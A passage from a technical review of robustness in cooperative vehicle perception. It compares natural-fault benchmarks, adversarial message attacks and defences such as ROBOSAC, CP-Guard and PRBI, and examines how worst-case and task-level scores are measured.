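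Suppose one channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the ego agent, and a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 for a single foggy collaborator. The pooled mean is 1 and the pooled variance is 2. After normalization, the collaborator's values centre on +0.71 instead of 0, so pooling has corrected only part of its shift. The ego agent's values now centre on −0.71, although nothing was wrong with them. Each set has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1.

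To measure this contamination alone, Wang and colleagues ran a clean ego agent and corrupted collaborators through layers that pooled their statistics, then discarded the collaborators' maps before fusion so that fusion couldn't affect the comparison. The ego agent's AP@0.5 from its own map fell from 38.31 to 32.04 when it shared statistics with foggy collaborators, but by only 0.89 points when the collaborators were clean.

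The contamination depends on agents sharing a batch. Cars that each run the encoder on their own processor would not mix their statistics, so pooled normalization in simulation may make cooperation under this repair look more harmful than it would be on the road. The collaborator's own features would still drift.

### Normalizing each agent separately

Wang and colleagues propose a repair, AgentNorm, that computes the mean and variance of the collaborators' values from the current frame and keeps the ego agent's stored values. It needs no retraining, labels or extra messages, and it adds about 2.3 milliseconds to an average of 254 milliseconds per frame. The table gives the results for AttFuse at severity 5, with the share of the original 18.50-point gain in brackets. "Occlusion" means a black rectangle over half of each collaborator image.

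| Fault on collaborators | No repair, AP@0.5 | Pooled statistics, AP@0.5 | AgentNorm, AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 37.25 (−6%) | 40.65 (13%) | 51.98 (74%) |
| Motion blur | 36.48 (−10%) | 42.90 (25%) | 49.83 (62%) |
| Brightness | 42.37 (22%) | 53.87 (84%) | 55.59 (93%) |
| Occlusion | 39.92 (9%) | 35.17 (−17%) | 35.63 (−14%) |

AgentNorm recovers most of the gain under fog and motion blur. These faults alter the whole image, and much of their effect on the network is a change in the mean and spread of its values, which a new mean and variance can undo. The correction has to begin in the image encoder. In fog, the team still reached 51.92 AP with the correction only in the encoder, but fell to 31.37 with it only in the later layers, which process the ground grid.

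Under occlusion, AgentNorm caused the harm from collaborators that it was designed to prevent. The occluded team was 1.61 points better than the ego agent alone without AgentNorm, and 2.68 points worse with it. Half of each image is gone, and rescaling the remaining values can't bring back a car that was behind the black rectangle. The black area also enters the new mean and variance, which may distort the usable half.

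The team keeps 74% of its gain in fog. Wang and colleagues also report 74%, but the match is a coincidence, because theirs is the share of the gap closed between the unrepaired team and a reference model tuned on the correct labels, which scores 57.13 AP. AgentNorm also slightly raises the score on clean images, from 56.81 to 57.85, and measured against that higher score, the team keeps 70% of its gain in fog.

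The fog result extends beyond AttFuse. AgentNorm raised V2X-ViT's score with foggy collaborators from 29.69 to 58.86, and it beat both alternatives under fog and motion blur on all four models tested. But every collaborator in a frame had the same simulated fault, and its severity stayed constant throughout the sequence. The method loses its advantage over pooling when the ego agent has that fault too.

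Results on the real images of DAIR-V2X-C are similar, but the scores are so low that only the direction of the results is informative. The clean team scores 10.83 AP@0.5 and the car alone 1.65. Wang and colleagues damaged only the roadside images. At severity 5, fog, snow, frost and excessive brightness each lowered the team's score to between 1.16 and 1.50, below that of the car alone. AgentNorm raised those four scores to between 5.17 and 6.08, recovering 38 to 48% of the clean team's gain over the car alone. It improved on the unrepaired team in nine of ten settings, and in the tenth the two scores differed by 0.04 points.

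### Help and harm in RCP-Bench

Du and colleagues score help and harm separately, with a Positive Collaborative Coefficient (PosC) for clean collaborators helping a degraded ego agent and a Negative Collaborative Coefficient (NegC) for degraded collaborators harming a clean one. The formulas below are inferences from the published scores for CoBEVT, which they fit. For a fault $c$,

$$\mathrm{NegC}_c = \frac{100 - \mathrm{AP}(\text{clean ego, collaborators with } c)}{100 - \mathrm{AP}(\text{clean ego alone})}$$

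$$\mathrm{PosC}_c = 1 - \frac{100 - \mathrm{AP}(\text{ego with } c\text{, clean collaborators})}{100 - \mathrm{AP}(\text{ego with } c\text{ alone})}$$

NegC and PosC both compare how far scores fall short of a perfect 100. A NegC above 100% means the ego agent would do better alone. A PosC of 20% means clean collaborators removed a fifth of the ego agent's shortfall. The averages, mNegC and mPosC, cover ten faults and leave out fog, frost, snow and timing misalignment. The two faults that pushed AttFuse below its baseline in the AgentNorm tests were motion blur and fog, and the averages include only motion blur.

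With a clean ego agent and motion blur on its collaborators, CoBEVT scored 31.70 AP@0.5, against 35.68 for a car alone. Cooperation lowered the car's accuracy by about a ninth, but NegC is 68.30 / 64.32, or 106.19%, which looks close to the break-even value of 100%. NegC has a low ceiling, because a team that detected nothing would score only 100 / 64.32, or 155%. With the 1.65 baseline from DAIR-V2X-C, the ceiling would be 101.7%. A NegC slightly above 100% can therefore mean a large loss of accuracy, especially where the baseline is weak.

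On OPV2V-C at AP@0.3, all seven models that fuse features have an mNegC above 100%, from 103.86% for V2X-ViT to 130.19% for AttFuse. On V2XSet-C at the same threshold, V2X-ViT, CoBEVT and the model that keeps the largest value in each cell all have an mNegC below 100%. Average harm therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. The mPosC figures at this threshold are less dependable, since the supplement lists AttFuse at 33.92% in one place and 27.94% in another.

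Du and colleagues also tested every combination of three faults on the ego agent and the same three on its collaborators, at a harsher setting than the benchmark's averages. Each cell below gives AP@0.5 for V2X-ViT, then for late fusion.

| Collaborators' cameras | Ego clean | Ego crashed | Ego dark | Ego blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.61 / 68.41 | 19.24 / 53.32 | 14.80 / 50.81 | 29.77 / 53.68 |
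| Crashed | 37.29 / 41.13 | 8.54 / 16.53 | 4.90 / 10.90 | 13.24 / 14.47 |
| Dark | 32.95 / 35.74 | 8.11 / 6.41 | 2.66 / 0.05 | 12.36 / 5.35 |
| Blurred | 39.22 / 41.92 | 10.65 / 13.37 | 7.25 / 9.85 | 16.12 / 14.56 |

The clean-ego column is directly comparable to the baseline of 35.68. Late fusion stays above the baseline under all three faults, but by only 0.06 points when the collaborators' cameras are dark. V2X-ViT falls below it under that fault. Across the full grid of seven models and three faults, a clean ego agent would have done better alone in 15 of the 21 combinations.

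The top row shows the opposite case, in which the ego agent needs help. When the ego cameras are dark, late fusion keeps 50.81 AP, while V2X-ViT keeps 14.80. Late fusion combines finished boxes, so an ego agent that detects nothing leaves its collaborators' boxes intact. V2X-ViT merges the ego agent's degraded features with its collaborators' good ones before detecting anything, which probably explains much of the difference.

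### What RCP-Drop and RCP-Mix changed

Besides RCP-Mix, Du and colleagues propose RCP-Drop, which randomly discards collaborators' data during training so that the network learns to work when some collaborators are missing. Neither method trains on corrupted images. All the modified versions below also recompute the normalization statistics on the test images, so the second row is the fair comparison for the last three.

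| Version | AttFuse clean AP@0.5 | AttFuse mNegC (%) | AttFuse mPosC (%) | CoBEVT clean AP@0.5 | CoBEVT mNegC (%) | CoBEVT mPosC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.13 | 121.59 | 16.97 | 40.49 | 111.48 | 14.29 |
| Recomputed statistics | 36.13 | 126.04 | 18.85 | 42.74 | 112.94 | 18.28 |
| With RCP-Mix | 43.12 | 114.97 | 22.51 | 48.25 | 109.11 | 23.44 |
| With RCP-Drop | 45.18 | 115.64 | 18.17 | 47.84 | 109.45 | 20.07 |
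| With both | 49.34 | 117.59 | 17.21 | 54.49 | 109.23 | 23.04 |

Recomputing the statistics increased the harm from bad collaborators in both models, as expected from the contamination Wang and colleagues found. RCP-Mix and RCP-Drop each reduced the harm. Using both gave the best clean score but did not reduce the harm further, and for AttFuse the harm was greater than with either change alone. Every version is still above 100%, so on average the ego agent would do better without its corrupted collaborators.

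Discarding more collaborators in training does not reliably make a network safer. When Du and colleagues fixed the discard rate for AttFuse at 30%, mNegC was 119.83% and mPosC was 20.94%. At 90%, mNegC was slightly worse (121.74%) and mPosC fell to 10.19%. RCP-Drop, which varies the rate during training, led to less harm than any fixed rate they tried. But part of the improvement may come from ordinary training choices. With the batch size raised from one to four, AttFuse's mNegC was 113.16% without RCP-Mix and 110.06% with it.

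### Weak baselines and discarded collaborators

Comparing a team with its ego agent alone works well when the ego agent's cameras are clean, but when they are damaged, the baseline score drops too. The PosC values for CoBEVT imply that a car alone scored about 6.4 AP@0.5 with crashed cameras, 5.3 with motion blur and almost zero in darkness. V2X-ViT therefore fails the comparison with 32.95 AP when only its collaborators' cameras are dark, but passes with 2.66 AP when every camera is dark. Using the clean baseline in both cases would avoid this, but an ego agent with damaged cameras could not reach that baseline alone.

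The single-agent baseline can also be weak on clean images. On DAIR-V2X-C, severity-3 fog on the roadside camera lowered the team to 1.65 AP, the same score the car gets alone. That team passes the test even though it kept only 15% of its clean accuracy, while the OPV2V team in fog kept 66% and fails. Either result would mislead someone who only wants to know how many objects the detector finds.

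The share of gain kept becomes unstable when cooperation brings little gain on clean images. In RCP-Bench, F-Cooper's clean team scored 34.85 AP@0.5, which is 0.83 points below the car alone. When the collaborators' images were blurred, the team scored 25.70, or 9.98 points below the car alone. Dividing −9.98 by −0.83 gives a share of about 12, which implies that the team kept twelve times its gain, when in fact it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The ratio is meaningful only if the clean gain is positive and clearly larger than its measurement error.

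The result also depends on the choice of solo detector. Wang and colleagues used the cooperative network itself, with all messages removed, as the baseline. Du and colleagues compared every model with one separate detector that has no fusion. A network trained with messages may do poorly without them, which would lower its baseline and make the test easier to pass. The claim that a driver is no worse off for joining is better tested against the best single-car detector the driver could have had instead.

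An ego agent that discards every message always passes this test, because it can never do worse than working alone. It also has 100% retention when only the collaborators have bad images, because nothing they send affects it. But in the OPV2V tests, it would miss the 18.50-point gain from collaboration when the collaborators' images were clean. Passing the test is therefore meaningful only if the gain on clean images is reported too.

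Discarding only the harmful messages would be a better policy, but the ego agent has no correct labels on the road and has to guess which messages are harmful. Wang and colleagues tried removing the cells of a collaborator's map that had drifted furthest from normal. This did worse than removing the same number of cells at random in all 24 combinations they tested, so unusual features are not necessarily harmful. They also tried switching AgentNorm on only when a collaborator's statistics looked abnormal. Under severe motion blur, this rule triggered in only 5% of AttFuse's collaborator frames, and the score was 36.99, compared with 49.83 when AgentNorm was applied everywhere.

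*CoReQ* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for LiDAR and radar, gives poor observations less weight instead of discarding them. The network estimates a quality $q$ between 0 and 1 for each location in an agent's map and adds $\beta \max(\log q, -\tau)$ to the score that sets that location's weight in fusion. The constant $\tau$ caps the penalty, so a mostly blind car can still contribute the one object it has in clear view. But bad observations also keep some influence, so the design can't guarantee that the ego agent is never worse off than it would be alone. In snow, the system reached 69.89 AP@0.7, 4.61 points above the best competing method.

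A score over a whole dataset cannot show that a team never does worse than an agent working alone, because the team can score higher overall and still miss a pedestrian the lone agent would have detected. Wang and colleagues counted detections frame by frame in a sample of 115 frames with foggy collaborators. AgentNorm detected 747 of 1,390 objects and the unrepaired team detected 555, but AgentNorm detected fewer than the unrepaired team in eight of the frames. The same count against the ego agent alone would directly test whether the team ever does worse.

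## Measuring the worst case an attacker can cause

Security researchers put little weight on averages over random faults because an attacker can choose which fault occurs and when. Unlike fog, which degrades frames regardless of their content, an attacker can wait to corrupt the frame in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Suppose an attacker could alter a message in ten ways, nine of which leave a team at 60 AP while the tenth leaves it at 5. The average is 54.5, but an attacker who knows about the tenth will use it every time, leaving the team at 5.

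### The lowest score within the threat model

Let $x$ stand for the images and messages in a test, $\delta$ for an alteration to them, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of alterations that the threat model allows. The worst-case score is

$$S_{\min} = \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{AP}(x + \delta)$$

Nobody can find this minimum by trying everything, since a feature map of 100 × 100 × 100 values gives an attacker a million numbers to change. Researchers instead run an attack, a procedure that searches $\mathcal{A}$ for a damaging alteration. Whatever it finds is only one member of the set, so the true minimum may be lower still:

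$$L \le S_{\min} \le \mathrm{AP}(x + \delta_{\text{found}})$$

The score under any tested attack is an upper bound on the worst-case score, and a better search for attacks can only lower that bound. A lower bound $L$ requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed alteration can push the score below $L$.

An ego agent that ignores all messages has the simplest certificate, because its ego-only baseline is also its worst-case score against altered messages. Voting can provide a guarantee for a team that shares messages. Suppose each agent sends a list of boxes, at most $k$ agents are compromised, and the ego agent keeps an object only if at least $k+1$ agents report it. The attackers have at most $k$ votes, so they can't add an object that no honest agent reported. An object with $v$ votes before the attack keeps at least $v-k$ of them, so it survives if $v \ge 2k+1$. The share of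 real objects with at least $2k+1$ votes is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the share detected under attack. This minimum would be low on OPV2V, where a frame has about three agents on average and an object would need three votes to be sure of surviving one attacker.

None of the defences below has a certified lower bound on AP. Several of the papers include a table row labelled "lower bound", but it gives the ego-only score, and an undefended team under attack can score far below that.

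### Altered images and altered messages

For altered images and altered messages alike, a threat model has to settle the same four matters, but the answers differ.

| To be stated | Altered scene or images | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The detector, the camera positions, the defence | The shared encoder and fusion module, the defence, other agents' messages |
| Size of the change | Area of a printed pattern, or how far pixel values may move | How far feature values may move, and over how much of the ground grid |
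| Number of agents | Every camera that has the pattern in view | How many senders are compromised, and whether the ego agent may be one |
| Timing and persistence | Distances, angles and light in which a fixed pattern must work | Which frames, how many in a row, and the time available to compute each message |

A printed pattern limits the attacker because it stays the same from frame to frame and has to work from several viewpoints at once, but it requires no access to any vehicle's software. Published tests on cooperative detectors deal almost entirely with messages, and mostly with LiDAR features, so their figures are of little use for estimating the effect of altered camera images.

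Studies of message-based attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the whole model. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that this is realistic, because agents need the same model to understand each other's features, so anyone who takes over one vehicle gets a copy.

The permitted size of the change is harder to justify. In an image, a small limit is meant to match what a person would overlook. People don't look at feature maps, so a limit on a message can only match what a software filter would let through. Tao and colleagues allow each feature value to change by up to 1.0, while *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) sets the magnitude at 0.5. These limits can't be compared directly, because different encoders produce features on different scales.

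### ROBOSAC and the clean group

Tu and colleagues published an early attack on shared feature maps in 2021. Tao and colleagues reran it on Adv-OPV2V, a set of simulated attack scenarios with three to five cars each, where it lowered AP@0.5 by 62.7 points. ROBOSAC, a defence that Li and colleagues proposed, relies on damage being this easy to detect.

In ROBOSAC, the ego agent first detects objects using only its own sensor. It then picks a random group of teammates, fuses their messages with its own features, and compares the resulting bounding boxes with its original ones. If the two sets overlap enough, it uses the group's result. If not, it draws another group, and after a fixed number of failures it uses only its own detections for that frame.

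Take five teammates, one of them an attacker. Four of the ten possible pairs include the attacker, so a random pair is clean with probability 0.6. Six draws all fail with probability $0.4^6 = 0.004$, which leaves a 99.6% chance of at least one clean pair. Five draws give 98.98%, just short of 99%. The published formula for the number of draws $N$ is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]} \right\rceil$$

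where $\eta$ is the share of attackers, $s$ the group size and $p$ the desired probability of success. It gives five draws for this case, because $(1-\eta)^s$ puts the chance of a clean pair at $0.8^2 = 0.64$, as if the same teammate could fill both places. The error grows with the size of the group:

| Group size | True chance that a group is clean | Draws by the formula | Draws needed for 99% | Expected success with the formula's draws | Measured success |
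|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 99.2% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 99.0% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 7 | 10 | 97.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 9 | 21 | 86.6% | 89% |

The rates Li and colleagues measured fit the exact count well, most visibly for groups of four. With two attackers and groups of three, the formula's 19 draws should succeed in 86.5% of frames by the exact count, and they succeeded in 86%.

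Random sampling is meant for larger teams and isn't the most efficient method for one this small. An ego agent that never repeats a pair needs at most five draws, since only four pairs contain the attacker, and testing the five teammates one by one also takes five checks. Time also limits the number of checks. On the test hardware, detection took 17 milliseconds alone and 27 with a group, so seven checks take up roughly the whole 200 milliseconds between frames in this dataset. At OPV2V's ten frames a second, only three would fit.

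The ROBOSAC defence worked well against the attacks in its own test, which used a six-vehicle scene from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset with LiDAR. The ego agent scored 63.5 AP@0.5 alone and 81.3 with five honest teammates. One attacker lowered the undefended team's score to 39.7. ROBOSAC, drawing three teammates up to seven times, brought it back to 77.3, which preserved 78% of the original gain from cooperation.

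Li and colleagues also compared ROBOSAC with adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked messages. Training on PGD, a standard attack that searches for damaging changes in small steps, gave 75.6 AP@0.5 against PGD but only 43.2 against a different attack, Carlini & Wagner. ROBOSAC reached 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks, respectively. It checks for a large disagreement in the resulting boxes, whatever kind of alteration caused it. They name this reliance on large disagreements as a limitation, since a later attack might change the boxes subtly, though they knew of no such attack at the time.

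### Attacks that barely change AP

Within a year, *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) studied such an attack, in which the attacker adds one vehicle that doesn't exist or hides one that does. Every other box stays the same, so AP hardly changes. The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

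Tao and colleagues tested these attacks and their own, MVIG, against several defences on Adv-OPV2V. Each cell in the last three columns gives the defence's success rate, followed in brackets by its detection rate and false-alarm rate, all in per cent.

| Attack | Change in AP@0.5 | Attack success, no defence (%) | CAD | CP-Guard | ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack | −62.7 | 100 | 100 (71.3 / 2.2) | 100 (100 / 2.8) | 100 (100 / 1.9) |
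| 2024, added object | −1.9 | 92.4 | 83.5 (71.2 / 0.8) | 18.1 (9.6 / 2.4) | 12.0 (6.3 / 1.4) |
| 2024, hidden object | −3.6 | 98.0 | 90.1 (72.0 / 1.0) | 21.4 (11.0 / 1.7) | 14.2 (7.2 / 1.6) |
| MVIG, added object | −1.8 | 94.3 | 32.0 (58.7 / 9.1) | 17.2 (9.3 / 2.5) | 14.8 (7.9 / 1.3) |
| MVIG, hidden object | −4.2 | 96.8 | 78.2 (73.6 / 1.4) | 21.3 (11.5 / 1.2) | 12.2 (6.3 / 1.7) |

ROBOSAC stopped every instance of the 2021 attack but only about one in eight of the 2024 attacks. CP-Guard, a 2025 defence that also compares the team's output with the ego agent's, did only slightly better. A worst-case score in AP would not have revealed the problem, because a loss of 1.9 points looks minor even if the phantom car is directly ahead of the team.

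CAD, the countermeasure from the 2024 study, has agents exchange occupancy maps as well as features. Each map marks patches of ground as free, occupied or unknown, so the ego agent can check a reported vehicle against what others observed at that spot. CAD worked well against the attacks introduced in the same study. But a compromised agent also receives the maps, which show where no honest agent has a view. The MVIG attack uses that information, and it reduced CAD's success rate against added objects from 83.5% to 32.0%. The rate fell less for hidden objects, because the attacker can't choose where an existing vehicle is.

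The result also depends on how long the attack lasts. When the attack continued for three more frames, CAD's success rate against MVIG's added objects rose from 32.0% to 63.2%, and ROBOSAC's rose from 14.8% to 37.0%. Single-frame tests may therefore understate a defence's effectiveness if the attacker needs the added object to last long enough to affect the driving.

Most alarms could be false even at these low false-alarm rates, because honest agents should vastly outnumber attackers in ordinary traffic. Suppose one collaborator in 1,000 is malicious and CAD's rates against the 2024 added-object attack apply to each collaborator. CAD would have a 71% chance of flagging the attacker and would also flag about eight honest agents, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. At its 9.1% false-alarm rate under MVIG, CAD would flag about 91 honest agents.

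### CP-Guard and the choice of threshold

ROBOSAC works only if the share of attackers among its teammates is known or estimated first. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Its ego agent splits its collaborators into two groups, tests each group against its own output, and keeps splitting any group that fails until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest agents.

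CP-Guard was tested on V2X-Sim with a different task, labelling each patch of ground as road, vehicle, building and so on. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between predicted and true areas. Without an attack, the team scored 40.45 and the ego agent alone scored 37.09, so cooperation added only 3.36 points. The PGD attack lowered the undefended team's score to 14.34. CP-Guard restored it to 39.34, which preserved about two thirds of the gain from cooperation. Against the Carlini & Wagner attack, the defended team scored 37.95, which preserved about a quarter of the gain.

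Those results depend on the threshold for how much disagreement the ego agent tolerates. At 0.02, it failed to identify the attacker and scored 25.97, far worse than it did alone. At 0.15, it distrusted honest agents and scored 37.52, so cooperation added almost nothing to its score. Hu and colleagues chose 0.08 because it did best against PGD, the attack used in their main result. An operator, however, would have to set the threshold before knowing what the attacker will do.

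An extended version, *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed threshold with one that follows recent scores. It reports 80.4 AP@0.5 on V2X-Sim under PGD, against 77.9 for ROBOSAC, but the comparison is weak because the two defences may not have faced the same attack. The ROBOSAC row and the undefended score of 44.2 are identical to those in the 2023 paper, which allowed changes of up to 0.5, while the CP-uniGuard experiments list a limit of 0.1.

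CP-uniGuard was also tested on real recordings from DAIR-V2X. Under a PGD attack, the undefended team scored 36.55 AP@0.5 and the defended team scored 58.31, close to the 59.43 of an unattacked team. But DAIR-V2X pairs one car with one roadside unit, so removing a compromised collaborator leaves the car alone. Either the car alone was almost as good as the team, or the defence did not remove the roadside unit in every frame. The results don't include a score for the car alone, which would show which explanation is correct.

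The theorems behind CP-uniGuard don't replace the missing certificate. One bounds the probability of misclassifying an agent by $(\alpha+\beta)\,m\,\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, for $n$ agents, $m$ attackers, and a single check with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$. Hu and colleagues conclude that $\alpha+\beta$ below 0.01 keeps the error under about 2% with 100 agents and ten attackers, but the formula gives a bound of 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70%. Another theorem assumes that the scores of contaminated groups are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but an attacker chooses those scores and has no reason to make them fit that assumption.

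Requiring collaborators to agree with the ego agent has a more basic problem. Collaborators are useful because they report things the ego agent can't detect, and every such report is a disagreement. A check strict enough to reject all false objects in the ego agent's blind spot would also reject the real ones. Hu and colleagues note that their defence may miss attackers who agree on a false object in the blind spot. They add that it may also fail when the ego agent's own sensor fails, because honest collaborators then look malicious. Heavy fog or a covered lens on the ego agent could have that effect, so a defence against attack may make a team less robust to ordinary faults.

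### Several attackers at once

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, raised the number of compromised agents from one to four. They tested Where2comm, a system in which agents send only the parts of their feature maps that the network rates as useful. Without an attack, it scored 91 AP@0.5 on OPV2V with LiDAR. The "Pretend Benign" attack keeps the altered features similar to honest ones.

| Attack | Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
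|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend Benign | None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| | ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| | LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| | GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |
| PGD | None | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | ROBOSAC | 74 | 75 | 70 | 68 |
| | LUCIA | 85 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | GLST | 81 | 78 | 78 | 68 |

LUCIA is the best defence in the table against one attacker but is nearly useless when there are two. It assigns an agent less trust the further its features lie from the other agents' features. A single attacker therefore stands out, but two attackers with similar features make each other look normal. With two Pretend Benign attackers, LUCIA gave honest agents an average trust of 0.68 and attackers 0.62. GLST, He and colleagues' proposed defence, also compares local detail and spatial structure with the ego agent's features. It gave honest agents 0.32 and attackers 0.02.

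These attackers worked independently, though the paper sometimes calls them coordinated. Attackers who planned together would have more options, so the scores are upper bounds in this respect too. The tables have no ego-only row, so they don't show whether 67 AP with four attackers is better than what the ego car would score using only its own sensors. Since a frame in OPV2V has only two to seven cars, four attackers can appear only in the larger scenes. The paper does not explain why ROBOSAC scores lower against one Pretend Benign attacker than against two.

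PGD reduces an undefended team's AP to 4, compared with 37 under Pretend Benign. With ROBOSAC in place, Pretend Benign does more damage, with an AP of 49 compared with 74 under PGD. PGD produced about 30 false boxes per frame, which a consistency check can easily detect, while Pretend Benign produced fewer than three. The most damaging attack on an undefended system can therefore be mild once a defence is added.

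### Teams in which nobody is trusted

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard treat the ego agent's own detections as the truth. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes attackers can corrupt the ego agent's features too, for instance by interfering with its LiDAR. Its defence, PRBI, uses the previous frame as the reference because traffic changes little between frames. In the paper's measurements, about 80% of detections carried over between frames in normal operation, but rarely more than 30% did under attack.

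For each frame, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups and compares each group's detections with the reference. It counts how often each vehicle is in a group that passes this comparison. A vehicle that is never in a passing group is probably malicious, and the overall share of passes gives an estimate of the number of attackers.

On V2X-Sim, with two attackers among five vehicles and one common fusion method, the PGD attack lowered AP@0.5 from 80.73 to 17.02, and the PRBI defense restored it to 68.93. A single vehicle working alone scored 56.35. How good the recovery looks depends on the measure: the team kept 85% of its pre-attack score, regained 81% of the lost points, and kept 52% of its gain over a single vehicle, with only three honest vehicles left to supply that gain. The 79.4 to 86.9% reported in the paper's abstract is the share of lost precision recovered, averaged over two overlap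 thresholds, although the abstract calls it the share of pre-attack precision. PRBI identified all attackers in every setting. It wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles when two of the five vehicles were attackers, and none in the other settings.

PRBI replaces the need for a trusted vehicle with three other requirements: a correct first frame, a fixed set of attackers and at least one honest vehicle. Its convergence argument also assumes that a group containing a malicious vehicle never passes, which would be false if that vehicle behaved honestly some of the time. Identifying the attackers takes longer in larger teams. It took two to four frames on average with five vehicles, but about 100 with 15 and up to 500 with 20. At V2X-Sim's five frames a second, 100 frames last 20 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 280 metres in that time.

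### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the defence and searches for alterations that defeat the whole system, including the check. It does so because the worst case is the minimum over everything in $\mathcal{A}$, including alterations that pass the check, and an attack designed for an undefended detector is not designed to find those. The attacker may also benefit from triggering the check, if that makes the ego agent reject honest collaborators.

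*From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of HetPoison, an attack that hides real objects from teams whose members have different sensors or encoders. Against a team protected by LUCIA, the version that keeps the altered features close to normal ones had a success rate of 32.5%, compared with 2.0% for the version without that component. Testing only the simpler version would have made LUCIA look almost perfect. GLST has not yet been tested against the stronger kind of attack, because the attackers in its experiments optimised against the detector and not against GLST's trust scores.

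A poor search also makes a system with no defence look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues attacked several cooperative systems on OPV2V-H, a version of OPV2V with mixed sensors, keeping each system and the limits on the size of the change the same across attacks. A common form of PGD lowered HEAL, which here combined a LiDAR car with a camera collaborator, from 86.6 AP@0.5 to 82.2. This was less damage than random noise caused, and would suggest a retention of 95%. A better-tuned search with 500 steps lowered the score to 27.7, and HetPoison lowered it to 20.0, a retention of 23%. For STAMP, a system with two different LiDARs, the clean score was 89.9 and the same three attacks lowered it to 72.7, 13.6 and 6.3.

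No attack is the strongest everywhere, so a careful evaluation runs several and reports the lowest score. With a looser limit on the change, the 500-step search beat HetPoison by one to four points on HEAL and STAMP. Even a deliberate estimate of the lowest possible score can be too high. CodeFilling, which sends features as entries from a fixed codebook, kept 78 to 87 AP under all the step-by-step searches. To estimate the most damage an attacker could do through its messages, Wang and colleagues flipped codes without any limit and obtained 68.6. HetPoison reached 70.9, which they describe as close to the maximum damage, but they also list a HetPoison result of 64.6, which is lower than their estimate.

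### Realistic limits on the attacker

Many engineers find these worst cases unrealistic. Attackers on the road don't have the correct labels for the current frame, can't run the victim's detector hundreds of times between two messages, and may not know which model the victim uses. These engineers think a test that gives attackers all these advantages measures a danger no fleet will face, and that an average over plausible faults is a better guide.

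Worst-case tests often do give attackers unrealistic abilities, but averaging over attacks doesn't fix this. The threat model should exclude anything attackers can't do, and the score should be the minimum over the options that remain. Removing options from $\mathcal{A}$ can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged, so readers can check the effect of each restriction. An average assumes that the attacker picks at random, which is less realistic than any of the assumptions it was meant to replace.

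HetPoison works within such restrictions. While it runs, it uses no labels and has no access to the victim's detector, and it takes about two milliseconds per frame, well inside the 100 milliseconds between messages. It still cut STAMP to 6.3 AP. On two other systems, GenComm and UniTrans, step-by-step search did more damage than HetPoison, but it took 13 to 286 times as long as the deadline allows. The time limit does protect the team in those cases, at least against these methods. The main results assume that the attacker practised on a system of the same family as the victim's, and Wang and colleagues treat an attacker without that knowledge as a separate case.

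The minimum score over a realistic set of attacks doesn't show how often anyone will attack, which an operator also needs to know when deciding what to spend on defence. Scores obtained under different threat models also can't be compared directly. On V2X-Sim, PGD left an undefended team at 39.7 AP@0.5 in the ROBOSAC experiments and at 17.02 in the PRBI experiments. But the PRBI team had two attackers among five vehicles, while the ROBOSAC team had one among six, and the two teams used different fusion methods, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the PRBI team was more fragile.

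## Measuring whether the task still succeeds

Even a worst-case detection score only measures how accurately a system draws boxes around objects. Roboticists object that a box has no value in itself. A car uses it to decide when to brake, and a drone uses it to hold its place in a formation. They argue that researchers should instead measure robustness by whether the machines collide or arrive, how far they stray from their path, or whether they make the right decision.

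The main argument for this view is that equal losses of AP can have very different consequences. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s², so that it stops in about 16 metres. In one frame, its detector misses a parked car 90 metres ahead, and in another it misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If both objects belong to the same class and the two missing boxes would have had the same confidence, AP falls by the same amount. But the car has 5.3 seconds, or 53 more frames at ten a second, to detect the parked car and still stop, and only two more frames to detect the pedestrian in time.

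Giving nearby objects more weight in AP would capture part of this difference, but not the car's speed, the pedestrian's direction, or how the planner (the software that sets the car's path and speed) responds to a late detection.

### Two drones that steer by a landmark

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, tested how bad detections affected robots' movement in 16 real-time experiments. Two small quadrotors had to fly 0.9 metres apart. Each worked out its position by detecting the same ground vehicle in its camera images, and they exchanged positions over Wi-Fi. The attack targeted only the second quadrotor's detections.

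A drone estimates its distance from the vehicle as $z = fW/w$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length, $W$ the vehicle's known width and $w$ the width of the detected box. A box that is 15% too wide therefore makes the drone underestimate the distance by about 13%. If the attack makes the detector label the vehicle as an aeroplane, the drone gets no position measurement. Its Kalman filter, which combines predictions with new measurements, then extrapolates from the measured velocity, and small errors add up until the next detection.

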